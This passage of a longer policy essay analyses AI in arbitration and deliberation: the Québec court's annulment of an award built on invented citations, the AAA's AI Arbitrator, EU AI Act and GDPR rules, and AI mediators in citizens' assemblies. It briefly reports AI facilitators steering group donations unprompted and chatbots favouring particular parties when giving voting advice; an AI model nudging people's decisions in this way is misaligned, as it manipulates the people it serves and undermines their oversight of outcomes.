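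### A claim that came too late

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Québec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the legal sources it relied on did not exist. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

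Centre de Santé Osman houses adults on behalf of a Montréal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. It signed two contracts in August 2019, but the authority sent no residents for a long time and paid nothing for the places the centre had kept available. The unpaid amount was an estimated C$1,225,000.

Under a national agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a formal notice of the dispute. The authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021, but ARIHQ did not send the notice until August 1, 2024. The two sides chose the lawyer Michel Jeanniot from the agreement's list of ten arbitrators. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

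Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because Québec's Civil Code allows three years to sue for breach of contract and does not let a contract change that period. Sheehan rejected this argument because a legal mistake is not a ground for annulling an award. In any case, Québec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

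### Five sources that nobody could find

Their second argument succeeded. The award quoted an article by Frédéric Bachand, whose name it spelled two ways, but the article could not be found. It relied on three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. It also cited an arbitration involving the hospital CHU Ste-Justine as proof that an arbitrator had accepted a 30-day deadline in a contract. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that no such award existed. A real case with a similar reference number concerned a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, not in a contract.

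Jeanniot used only these five sources to support his own reasoning. The award's other citations appeared in its summary of the parties' arguments.

The health authority said that the court needed an expert witness to conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that Osman and ARIHQ only had to show that he had more likely than not used it, and that the false citations were enough evidence. He found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had given up his role of checking the result.

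The second half of that finding is much better supported than the first. Five false sources leave little doubt that nobody checked them. They also make AI use very likely, because language models are known to produce realistic references to cases that don't exist. But they don't show whether AI made the decision or only supplied support for it.

According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he had drafted the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and trusted the service instead of checking them. The judgment mentions no evidence from him about how he worked.

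If Jeanniot's account is true, the decision to dismiss the claim was his own in a way that Susan the recruiter's was not. The same can't be said of his legal reasons, because invented cases appeared in the text of the award as well as in the footnotes. In the text, he told Osman that the Court of Appeal had confirmed that such clauses were valid if they were clear and reasonable. Jeanniot can't have formed a view of that ruling, because it doesn't exist.

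It is also a problem that Jeanniot, by his own account, formed his view before looking for support. Sheehan quotes the Court of Appeal's remark that people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it is wrong. A real search might have tested Jeanniot's view, since it could have turned up the 120-day ruling, which would have helped him, or an award mentioned in the judgment in which another arbitrator decided the same question differently. A tool that produces support on request, whether or not the support is real, removes that test.

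### The comparison with law clerks

Sheehan did not ban AI. He accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators, draw on the lawyers' notes and consult colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for writing the reasons and no outsider appears to have taken control. He also cited the Canadian Judicial Council, which forbids judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, however capable.

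Mayer Brown sums this up by saying that AI may assist but must not drive the decision, though the court did not use that phrase. The distinction is clearest at the extremes. A clerk assists by finding three cases for the arbitrator to read, but drives the decision by writing a whole award that the arbitrator only checks for spelling. Many clerks work somewhere in between, for example by drafting an analysis that the arbitrator reads closely and mostly keeps.

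The comparison works well for responsibility, because the arbitrator answers for the award no matter who made the mistake. It works less well for trust, because a good clerk will admit that a search found nothing, and a clerk who invents a case can lose her job.

AI tools also affect the secrecy of deliberations. Québec law requires arbitrators not to discuss a case with outsiders while they are deciding it, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan warned that information typed into an AI tool enters its database and may appear in answers to other users. That depends on the service and its settings, so an arbitrator should know how a chatbot handles data before pasting a confidential file into it.

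The health authority relied on Federal Court rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' files. Sheehan pointed out that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. So for him the deciding factor is who made the decision, but evidence of that is hard to get in arbitration because arbitrators deliberate in secret.

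### If every citation had been real

If the five citations had been genuine, the award would almost certainly have stood. Osman would have had no sign that Jeanniot had used AI, and the court had already rejected Osman's other argument. Sheehan noted that even a surprising or legally weak award is safe from review.

Two hypothetical arbitrators, Anna and Ben, use AI differently. Anna studies the file for a week, decides for herself, and asks an AI tool for a few extra cases, which she doesn't check. Ben uploads the file to a chatbot, asks who should win, adopts its answer and checks every citation. Ben has delegated far more of his judgement than Anna, but hers is the award a court is likely to annul. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented cases. The Québec judgment doesn't answer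 this, and detection will get harder if AI tools cite real cases more reliably.

The judge's finding that the false citations mattered is also open to question. Under Québec law, a court has to consider how far a breach of procedure affected the award. Sheehan reasoned that a party could reasonably think proper checking would have led the arbitrator to reconsider, and concluded that the breach probably had an important effect on the result. But he also cites a real Court of Appeal ruling that supports much the same conclusion as the award. The conflicting award by another arbitrator makes a different result possible, though hardly probable. Sheehan's other reason, that parties will lose faith in arbitration if courts enforce awards based on imaginary law, is more convincing.

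The judge limited his ruling accordingly, so an award may survive if the arbitrator made only minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. Other countries might set a different threshold. Mayer Brown explains that in England a challenger must show substantial injustice, meaning that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Under French law, only a natural person can carry out an arbitrator's mandate, so a French court could annul an award that AI had in effect decided.

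Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman therefore won a second hearing but not the money it claimed, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again for the same reason, this time citing real cases. Sheehan also awarded legal costs, which the losing side normally pays. Here that is the health authority, although the arbitrator made the mistake.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

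An American challenge to an award ended before any judge considered the use of AI. LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes both sides' filings. LaPaglia argued that the contract required a human to decide the case because it promised a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons.

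LaPaglia's evidence was much weaker than Osman's. The award contained statements that nobody had made at the hearing, including one that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. LaPaglia's lawyers said that this was false and typical of AI. But an arbitrator who knows a little about video games could add a wrong fact from memory, whereas people seldom remember court decisions that don't exist. A law clerk on LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph looked AI-written. It answered that features such as awkward phrasing suggested so, but this is weak evidence because plenty of people write awkwardly.

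Valve replied that this covered one paragraph of a 27-page award. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer for AI-fabricated citations, and that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because it did not involve the $75,000 needed to bring such a case in federal court. A ruling on AI might not have helped LaPaglia. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explains that federal law lets courts overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, behaved improperly or was biased. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough.

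States may try to set a clearer rule. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal arbitration law, which generally requires courts to respect the process the parties agreed to.

### An AI arbitrator that both sides agree to

If the parties' agreement is what counts, they could agree to AI from the start. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that has run arbitrations since 1926, began to offer AI arbitration in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) described the AAA's "AI Arbitrator" as the first tool that a major arbitral institution uses to generate awards. At launch, it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents, without witnesses.

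The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Construction specialists then labelled examples to refine it. Both sides must opt in, and if either refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.

A case follows the steps set out in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and on its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

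1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence online.
2. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award.

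Suppose a tiler claims $40,000 for work on a hotel, and the builder deducts $15,000 because the tiler finished two weeks late. The contract allowed extra time only with a signed form. She has no form, but she has a text message in which the site manager agreed to the delay.

In the second step she can make sure the summary mentions the text message. This is a better safeguard than most respondents to a consultation get. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the arbitrators in those 1,500 cases usually insisted on signed forms, the AI may treat the message as irrelevant, and only the human arbitrator could object.

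The AAA's descriptions of the AI's role don't quite match. On its web page, the AAA says the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, had the human arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. In February 2026 the AAA added "revising as needed". Another rule already allowed the arbitrator to rewrite the draft, so the change mainly makes that permission harder to overlook.

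### What consent covers

Consent removes the main objection raised in the Québec case. The tiler and the builder know that AI will draft the award, so they can't object to that, but they can object if the human never reviews the draft, because they agreed to human review.

Parties do lose the choice of arbitrator, which Sheehan considered important. Osman and the health authority at least picked a name from a list of ten. In the AAA's process, the AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and the rules don't specify how. If a party objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, the AAA will remove the arbitrator, but the AI also selects the replacement.

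Requiring both sides to agree also limits how many people use the system. It had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). That is understandable, because once a dispute has started, a party who hopes to delay payment has no reason to choose a faster process.

The AAA has since extended the tool to two-party commercial cases decided on documents. Its web page advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster, but does not give the number of completed cases. Akin Gump reported nearly the same figures from trials in February, before the first award, so the figures began as test results.

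The AAA has also projected that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger saving of 40–50%. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the steps from filing to award take at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding time for feedback on the summaries. The projection can therefore hold only if the parties work faster than the rules require or the AAA measures from a point later than filing.

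To win over sceptics, the AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of reasoning to predict a result from one party's submission. If the tiler or the builder tries it, the simulator will have only that party's evidence. Both could get an encouraging prediction and agree to the AI arbitrator because each expects to win. The rules let parties who want a more realistic test agree to a non-binding award, which neither side can use as evidence in another case.

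### What the signature proves

The human signature helps make the award enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award's standing under federal law would be doubtful if no human signed off on it. The law firm Akin Gump adds that the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, refers to awards "made by arbitrators". The firm also notes that EU law classifies tools that work this way as high-risk.

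A signature is very weak evidence that somebody reviewed the draft, since Jeanniot also issued his award under his own name. The AAA's arbitrators are trained to oversee the system, which he may not have been, but they also work under pressure. The award is due within five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. The claimant's $2,500 fee covers both the AAA and the arbitrator. Even if the arbitrator received all of it, it would pay for only about six hours of work at $400 an hour.

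Better evidence would start with a comparison of the AI's draft and the final award. If the draft gave the tiler $25,000 and the final award gave her $40,000, with a new paragraph about the text message, the arbitrator clearly did some work. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because he may have studied the whole file and agreed, or just signed. It would help to have a record of which documents he opened, or a short note, written before he saw any AI analysis, on who should win and why. The Stanford research funder's trial held back its AI reports for a similar purpose. In the AAA's process, by contrast, the arbitrator first sees the case through AI summaries, but he is asked for feedback on the analysis before the AI drafts the award. That feedback would be useful evidence if the AAA kept it.

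The AAA could also look across cases for signs that the drafts sway arbitrators. If arbitrators changed the winner in 3 out of 100 drafts, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. The AAA could give the same 100 files to two arbitrators who work separately and never see a draft. If they disagree about the winner in 20 cases, a good reviewer should probably disagree with the AI more than 3 times, and the drafts are likely to be swaying reviewers. The reviewers who saw Consult's themes already ticked raised the same doubt. A simpler check would be to put a deliberate mistake into some practice drafts and count how many arbitrators catch it.

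A losing party can do almost none of this. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness in a court case about the arbitration. They can ask for copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential, and it could well decide that the draft is. The tiler would therefore have to find a mistake in the award itself, as Osman did.

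### Who is liable if the draft is wrong?

Suppose the AI overlooks the text message when it analyses the issues, the arbitrator doesn't notice, and the tiler loses $15,000. She has ten business days to ask for a correction, but only of a clerical, typographical or calculation error. She can't appeal on the ground that the award is wrong, and the fee isn't refundable. She also can't sue the AAA or the arbitrator for the money, because the rules exclude all their liability for "any action or omission connected to the arbitration".

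Andrew Barton, the AAA vice president who oversees the system, told Akin Gump that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". The arbitrator has to give brief reasons in the award, so he is answerable to the tiler to that extent, but she can't question him about them afterwards. He is hardly accountable to her, because although the AAA can disqualify him for lack of diligence if it finds out, that wouldn't get her $15,000 back.

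Immunity for arbitrators is much older than AI, and it exists for a good reason. An arbitrator who expected the loser to sue might favour whichever side had more money for lawyers. American courts protect arbitrators much as they protect judges, and English law protects them unless they act in bad faith. If the arbitrator had read the text message and decided that the signed form mattered more, he should be safe from a lawsuit, however much the tiler disagreed.

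That reason doesn't apply nearly as well to the software. When an AI analysis omits a document that a party submitted, nobody has exercised the independent judgement that immunity is meant to protect. The failure looks more like a product defect. The AAA also helped to develop the system, deploys it, uses AI to pick the arbitrator, and alone interprets the rules. An institution with that much control over a decision would normally carry some of the risk. The exclusion doesn't name QuantumBlack, but the tiler probably has no contract with the firm, and she would have to prove that a flaw in the system, rather than the arbitrator's carelessness, cost her the money.

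The AAA could keep the arbitrator's immunity and still accept some responsibility for its software. If its records showed that the AI had left out a document and that the final award didn't mention it either, the AAA could refund the fee and pay for a new arbitrator to decide the case without AI. The builder would have to agree to this in advance, since he would be giving up an award in his favour. This arrangement would give the AAA a financial reason to check how carefully its arbitrators read the drafts.

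## What EU law requires of AI advisers and mediators

The tiler could do little about a bad draft because the rules she had agreed to excluded nearly all liability. In the European Union, legislation would give her some rights that an arbitration institution's rules could not take away. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. These include tools that draft binding arbitration awards but probably not tools that draft the common position of a citizens' assembly, although such a position could influence a decision that affects far more people.

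The Act calls the developer of an AI system the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the term also covers an organisation that has someone else build a system and then markets or uses it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A ministry that builds a tool for its own officials is both a provider and a deployer.

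### What makes a system high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. One is recruitment, so the Act covers software like Susan's. Point 8 concerns justice and democracy and has two parts:

- Point 8(a): systems intended to help judges or other judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and systems that dispute-resolution bodies use in a similar way.
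- Point 8(b): systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software for scheduling campaign staff, don't count.

The list is exhaustive and has no entry for advice to ministers, planning applications, public consultations or citizens' assemblies. EU legislators know that tools outside the list can do harm. A recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the example of biased tools that assess applications for public permits. The amendment lets organisations use sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias but, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), doesn't oblige them to look for it.

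A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how this works. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD).

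Under the draft, providers can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to make the final decision, because that requirement doesn't change what the system is for. The British government's statement that Consult makes no decisions would therefore not settle whether it is high-risk in the EU.

### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an otherwise high-risk system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The reasoning is that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate their characteristics or predict their behaviour, can never be exempt.

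The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders can qualify, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". A system that refers an official to general guidance may be preparatory, but one that recommends a result in a particular case is not. A provider can't qualify by splitting one system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses their combined effect.

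Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission tried to abolish the registration requirement through the amendment, but this change was dropped during the legislative process. Registration matters because outsiders can't challenge a wrongly claimed exemption unless they know the system exists.

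### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and requires that the design enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.

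Awareness of a bias may not do much to reduce its influence. In Fisher's experiment, a slanted adviser influenced people who noticed the slant about as much as those who didn't. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider that puts a warning on a judge's screen still has no control over how much time she has to read the file.

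Deployers control the working conditions of the person overseeing an AI system. Under Article 26, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They remain free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no minimum time for checking a draft. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The law firm DLA Piper also recommends recording every override and analysing the patterns, which would show a court, for example, whether its judges ever disagree with the software.

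Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it. Recital 96 mentions the administration of justice as a public service that private organisations may provide. It is unclear whether that includes a commercial arbitration institution.

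Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If Tom met these conditions, he could ask Susan's employer what role the software had played and what the main elements of the decision were. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. To challenge this one, Tom would need to know how heavily experience counted, but the employer who must explain the decision may not know either.

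The duties for Annex III systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 depends on the same classification and is unlikely to have any effect before then. According to Orrick, systems already on the market by that date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If a company launches a drafting tool for courts in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, judges could use it for more than two and a half years without these safeguards.

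### A judge's research assistant

The same product can be high-risk or not, depending on which functions its provider includes. The table uses examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not covered |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Not covered |
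| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Covered but exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it doesn't address | Covered but exempt |
| Analyses the facts and suggests how precedents apply | High-risk |
| Drafts the judgment | High-risk |

The Commission is trying to separate finding the law from interpreting it, which is harder than the table suggests. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tenant could withhold rent because of mould. A tool that analyses her description of the dispute and suggests which rulings apply is high-risk. The draft exempts a case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results, but she could type the same description into its search box. The database would also have to rank the rulings, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that a system that ranks material usually does more than a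 narrow procedural task.

The Commission would answer that the provider's intended purpose for the tool matters, not how a particular judge uses it. That makes the rule easier to apply before a product goes on sale. It also means that two judges could get nearly identical help, but the Act's safeguards would protect the parties in only one of the cases.

Jeanniot's award illustrates another gap, which is that point 8(a) covers tools for arbitrators but not tools for the parties' lawyers. If an arbitrator in Paris used a research service designed for law firms and it invented five authorities, the provider could say that it had never intended the service for arbitrators. The service could still be classified as high-risk, depending on the wording of its sales material. Under the draft's general principles, a product counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly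 applicable without consistently excluding those uses, especially if they are foreseeable.

### A consultation summariser

A tool like Consult or CAT would not be high-risk under the EU AI Act because Annex III doesn't include public consultations, so its provider wouldn't need the exemption for preparatory work. The transport department would have no duty under the Act to train an overseer or assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The villagers could not use Article 86 to ask why the minister never heard about the missing phone signal.

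The Commission's reasoning about visa documents suggests that this is a real omission. The Commission considers filing documents in fixed folders harmless partly because the system doesn't hide anything or judge what is useful. Consult also files comments under fixed themes, but it proposes those themes first, which affects whether the phone signal gets its own heading. If Annex III did cover consultations, a provider would struggle to argue that Consult's work was only a procedural task.

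Some general rules do apply. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Under Article 50 of the Act, whoever publishes AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

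A ministry that checks its AI-written summary can therefore publish it without a label. This makes sense if the check is thorough, but an official can correct every sentence in a summary without noticing that it leaves out a village.

### A mediator in a citizens' assembly

Point 8(b) is about elections and referendums, so it doesn't cover the Habermas Machine, which influences how members of an assembly vote when they choose between two drafts of a group statement. Point 8(a) doesn't fit either, because an assembly doesn't decide a legal dispute. Even in dispute resolution, the Commission excludes procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, which is what most assemblies produce. Experiments like DeepMind's are also exempt if the system exists only for scientific research.

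An assembly that advises voters would be a harder case. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of residents studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. If an EU country copied this and gave the panel an AI mediator, the statement would reach millions of voters shortly before a referendum, and the panel would want them to take it seriously.

The provider could reply that the mediator is meant to help the panel agree, not to influence the referendum. It could add that the draft guidelines exclude software that writes campaign material for a party to review and distribute, and that the panel likewise reviews its statement before voters see it. However, a party's leaflet is openly partisan, while voters may trust the panel's statement because it comes from ordinary residents. The draft guidelines don't cover this case. A provider that advertised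 its mediator as a way to guide undecided voters would have a much weaker argument.

The requirement of intention also excludes most of the steering that researchers have found. Under the draft guidelines, a system has to be directed towards influencing an election, and an incidental ability to do so isn't enough. Parisi's facilitators steered money away from the Global Fund for Women although nobody had told them to. A facilitator with the same unnoticed tendency would therefore fall outside point 8(b), even at a meeting about how to vote.

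Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI, in any setting, that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An organiser might break this rule by secretly instructing a mediator to misreport members' views, but almost certainly not by using one that just repeats the wrong person's proposal too often.

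Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That rule already applies to an AI facilitator in a chat, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal the facilitator's instructions.

### A voting-advice chatbot

A chatbot that asks about a voter's opinions and names the party that fits best is the clearest of the four cases. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because its recommendations can steer voters towards a party. But an online questionnaire with fixed scoring doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares users' answers with the parties' positions, would probably fall outside the Act.

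Voters can also ask an ordinary chatbot for voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that they put one of the same two parties first more than half the time. Under the draft guidelines, a general chatbot is not high-risk if it clearly refuses to give voting advice, or offers only neutral facts, such as those about registration and polling times.

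The draft is less clear about a chatbot without these safeguards. EPD takes it to mean that such a chatbot can count as a voting-advice tool, and wants the Commission to say so explicitly. The passage on foreseeable uses supports that reading. But the requirement that a system be directed towards electoral influence counts against it, since general chatbots aren't built mainly to influence elections.

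A developer could avoid the problem by making its chatbot refuse to name a party. The voter might still ask which housing policy works best and get an answer that favours one side, as Fisher's participants did. Under the draft, information about elections should be neutral, but there is no test for whether an answer about housing is slanted.

A political party that adapts a general chatbot for campaigning can become subject to a provider's duties if the new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk, even if the party only rewrote the chatbot's instructions.

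High-risk status would help a voter much less than someone in court. A voter who uses a chatbot at home isn't a deployer, because her use is personal, and she can't demand an explanation under Article 86, because nobody else made a decision about her. A newspaper that offered the chatbot would be a deployer, but as a private company it would probably not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The voter would depend mostly on the provider's duties to manage risks, check the data for bias and test the system's accuracy.

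### When a score is already the decision

Data protection law offers another way to challenge AI advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but they can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign every decision.

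The Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and broadly how it worked, but kept the weights secret and said that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

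The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The neighbour who wrote to the planning committee had the same problem. The ruling makes the organisation that produced the score answerable for explaining it, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act puts that duty on the deployer.

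Tom could benefit from this if an outside company scored the applicants and Susan nearly always followed its ranking. If her employer ran the software itself, the employer would probably have to provide the explanation. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice added that people must be told the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to describe how different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that Zeiser found inadequate.

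The court set no threshold for "strongly". If arbitrators almost never changed the winner named in an AI's draft, the drafts might count as decisions, as SCHUFA's scores did, unless the institution could show that its arbitrators had studied the files.

The ruling also gives groups little protection. The Habermas Machine processes personal data when it predicts how each participant will rank the drafts, and a shopkeeper could call that profiling, but the resulting statement is about the high street rather than him. Similarly, Consult might misfile the villagers' comments without making any decision about them as individuals.

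According to an article published by AlgoSoc, the GDPR's right to an explanation makes Article 86 less important, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. Article 86 still adds protection for people like Tom because it covers decisions in which a person played a real part. Neither right covers a policy that affects everyone in a town.

### Who pays for a badly steered decision?

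Authorities can fine organisations that break the AI Act, but the Act gives the people those organisations harm no right to compensation. Those people have to rely on liability law, which the new Product Liability Directive changes for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

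The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Suppose the women's refuge would have received €60,000 from the neighbourhood meetings but got €50,000 because of the facilitator. It can't claim the missing €10,000, both because it is an organisation and because the loss is purely financial. It also never had a right to the money, since residents were free to give it nothing.

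Physical injury would remove only some of these obstacles. Suppose a mediator omits a resident's warning about a dangerous junction from an assembly's statement on road safety, the council leaves the junction unchanged, and a lorry later hits a cyclist there. Her injury is of the right kind, but she must still prove that the omission caused it. If the warning would have given the assembly a 60% chance of recommending traffic lights, and the council a 70% chance of then installing them, the chance that the lights would have been there is only 42%. She would lose even in a court that asked only what was more likely than not. The presumption might not help her, because the doubt is about how people would have voted rather than how the software works.

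She would also have to prove that the mediator was defective. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product, though it does treat software as one. A summary that leaves out a warning could count as either a software failure or bad information, and courts have yet to decide which.

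The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people sue organisations that were at fault. Claimants would have had access to evidence about high-risk systems, and courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

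The refuge and the cyclist probably lost little as a result. The proposal deliberately excluded harm from a human decision when AI had only supplied information or advice. The reasoning was that such harm could be traced to a person in the usual way. That is reasonable when a doctor ignores an obvious error in a diagnosis, but it works badly for the 150 neighbourhood meetings, where the shift is visible only across all the meetings together.

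National law may offer a better remedy than compensation. If officials failed to consider responses properly, a court in some countries could annul the decision and make the ministry consult again. The fifty villagers would not be compensated, but the minister would have to consider their responses about the phone signal before replacing their timetables.

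## Who should control an AI mediator in a citizens' assembly

An AI mediator in a citizens' assembly is probably not high-risk under EU law, so the people who run the assembly have to make most of the rules for it themselves. Suppose a county picks 96 residents by lot to spend five weekends discussing floods. They can recommend building higher walls in the town or letting the river spill over farmland upstream. They sit at tables of eight, and four of the 96 are farmers. A company supplies an AI mediator that transcribes the discussions, summarises each table's views and drafts the final recommendation. The company, the county and the residents could each claim the right to tell it what to do.

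### Three proposals from 2026

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) argues that public bodies are not equipped to control AI deliberation tools. They have few technical staff, so suppliers interpret their specifications loosely, and officials often waive or make little use of their right to inspect the system. International norms exist for monitoring election technology, but not for AI in deliberation.

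DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, worries more about AI's effect on citizens' skills. Its paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) compares skills such as listening and reasoning to muscles that weaken without exercise. It borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer, under which a tool strengthens a skill if people keep the skill once the tool is gone, as people who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. Participants lose almost no practice when AI transcribes or translates. They lose more when it sorts the group's ideas into themes, work that one facilitator said "is the heart of the process".

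In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note that assemblies usually seat only 50 to 200 people. They want AI to help many more people deliberate, but not to reach conclusions for them.

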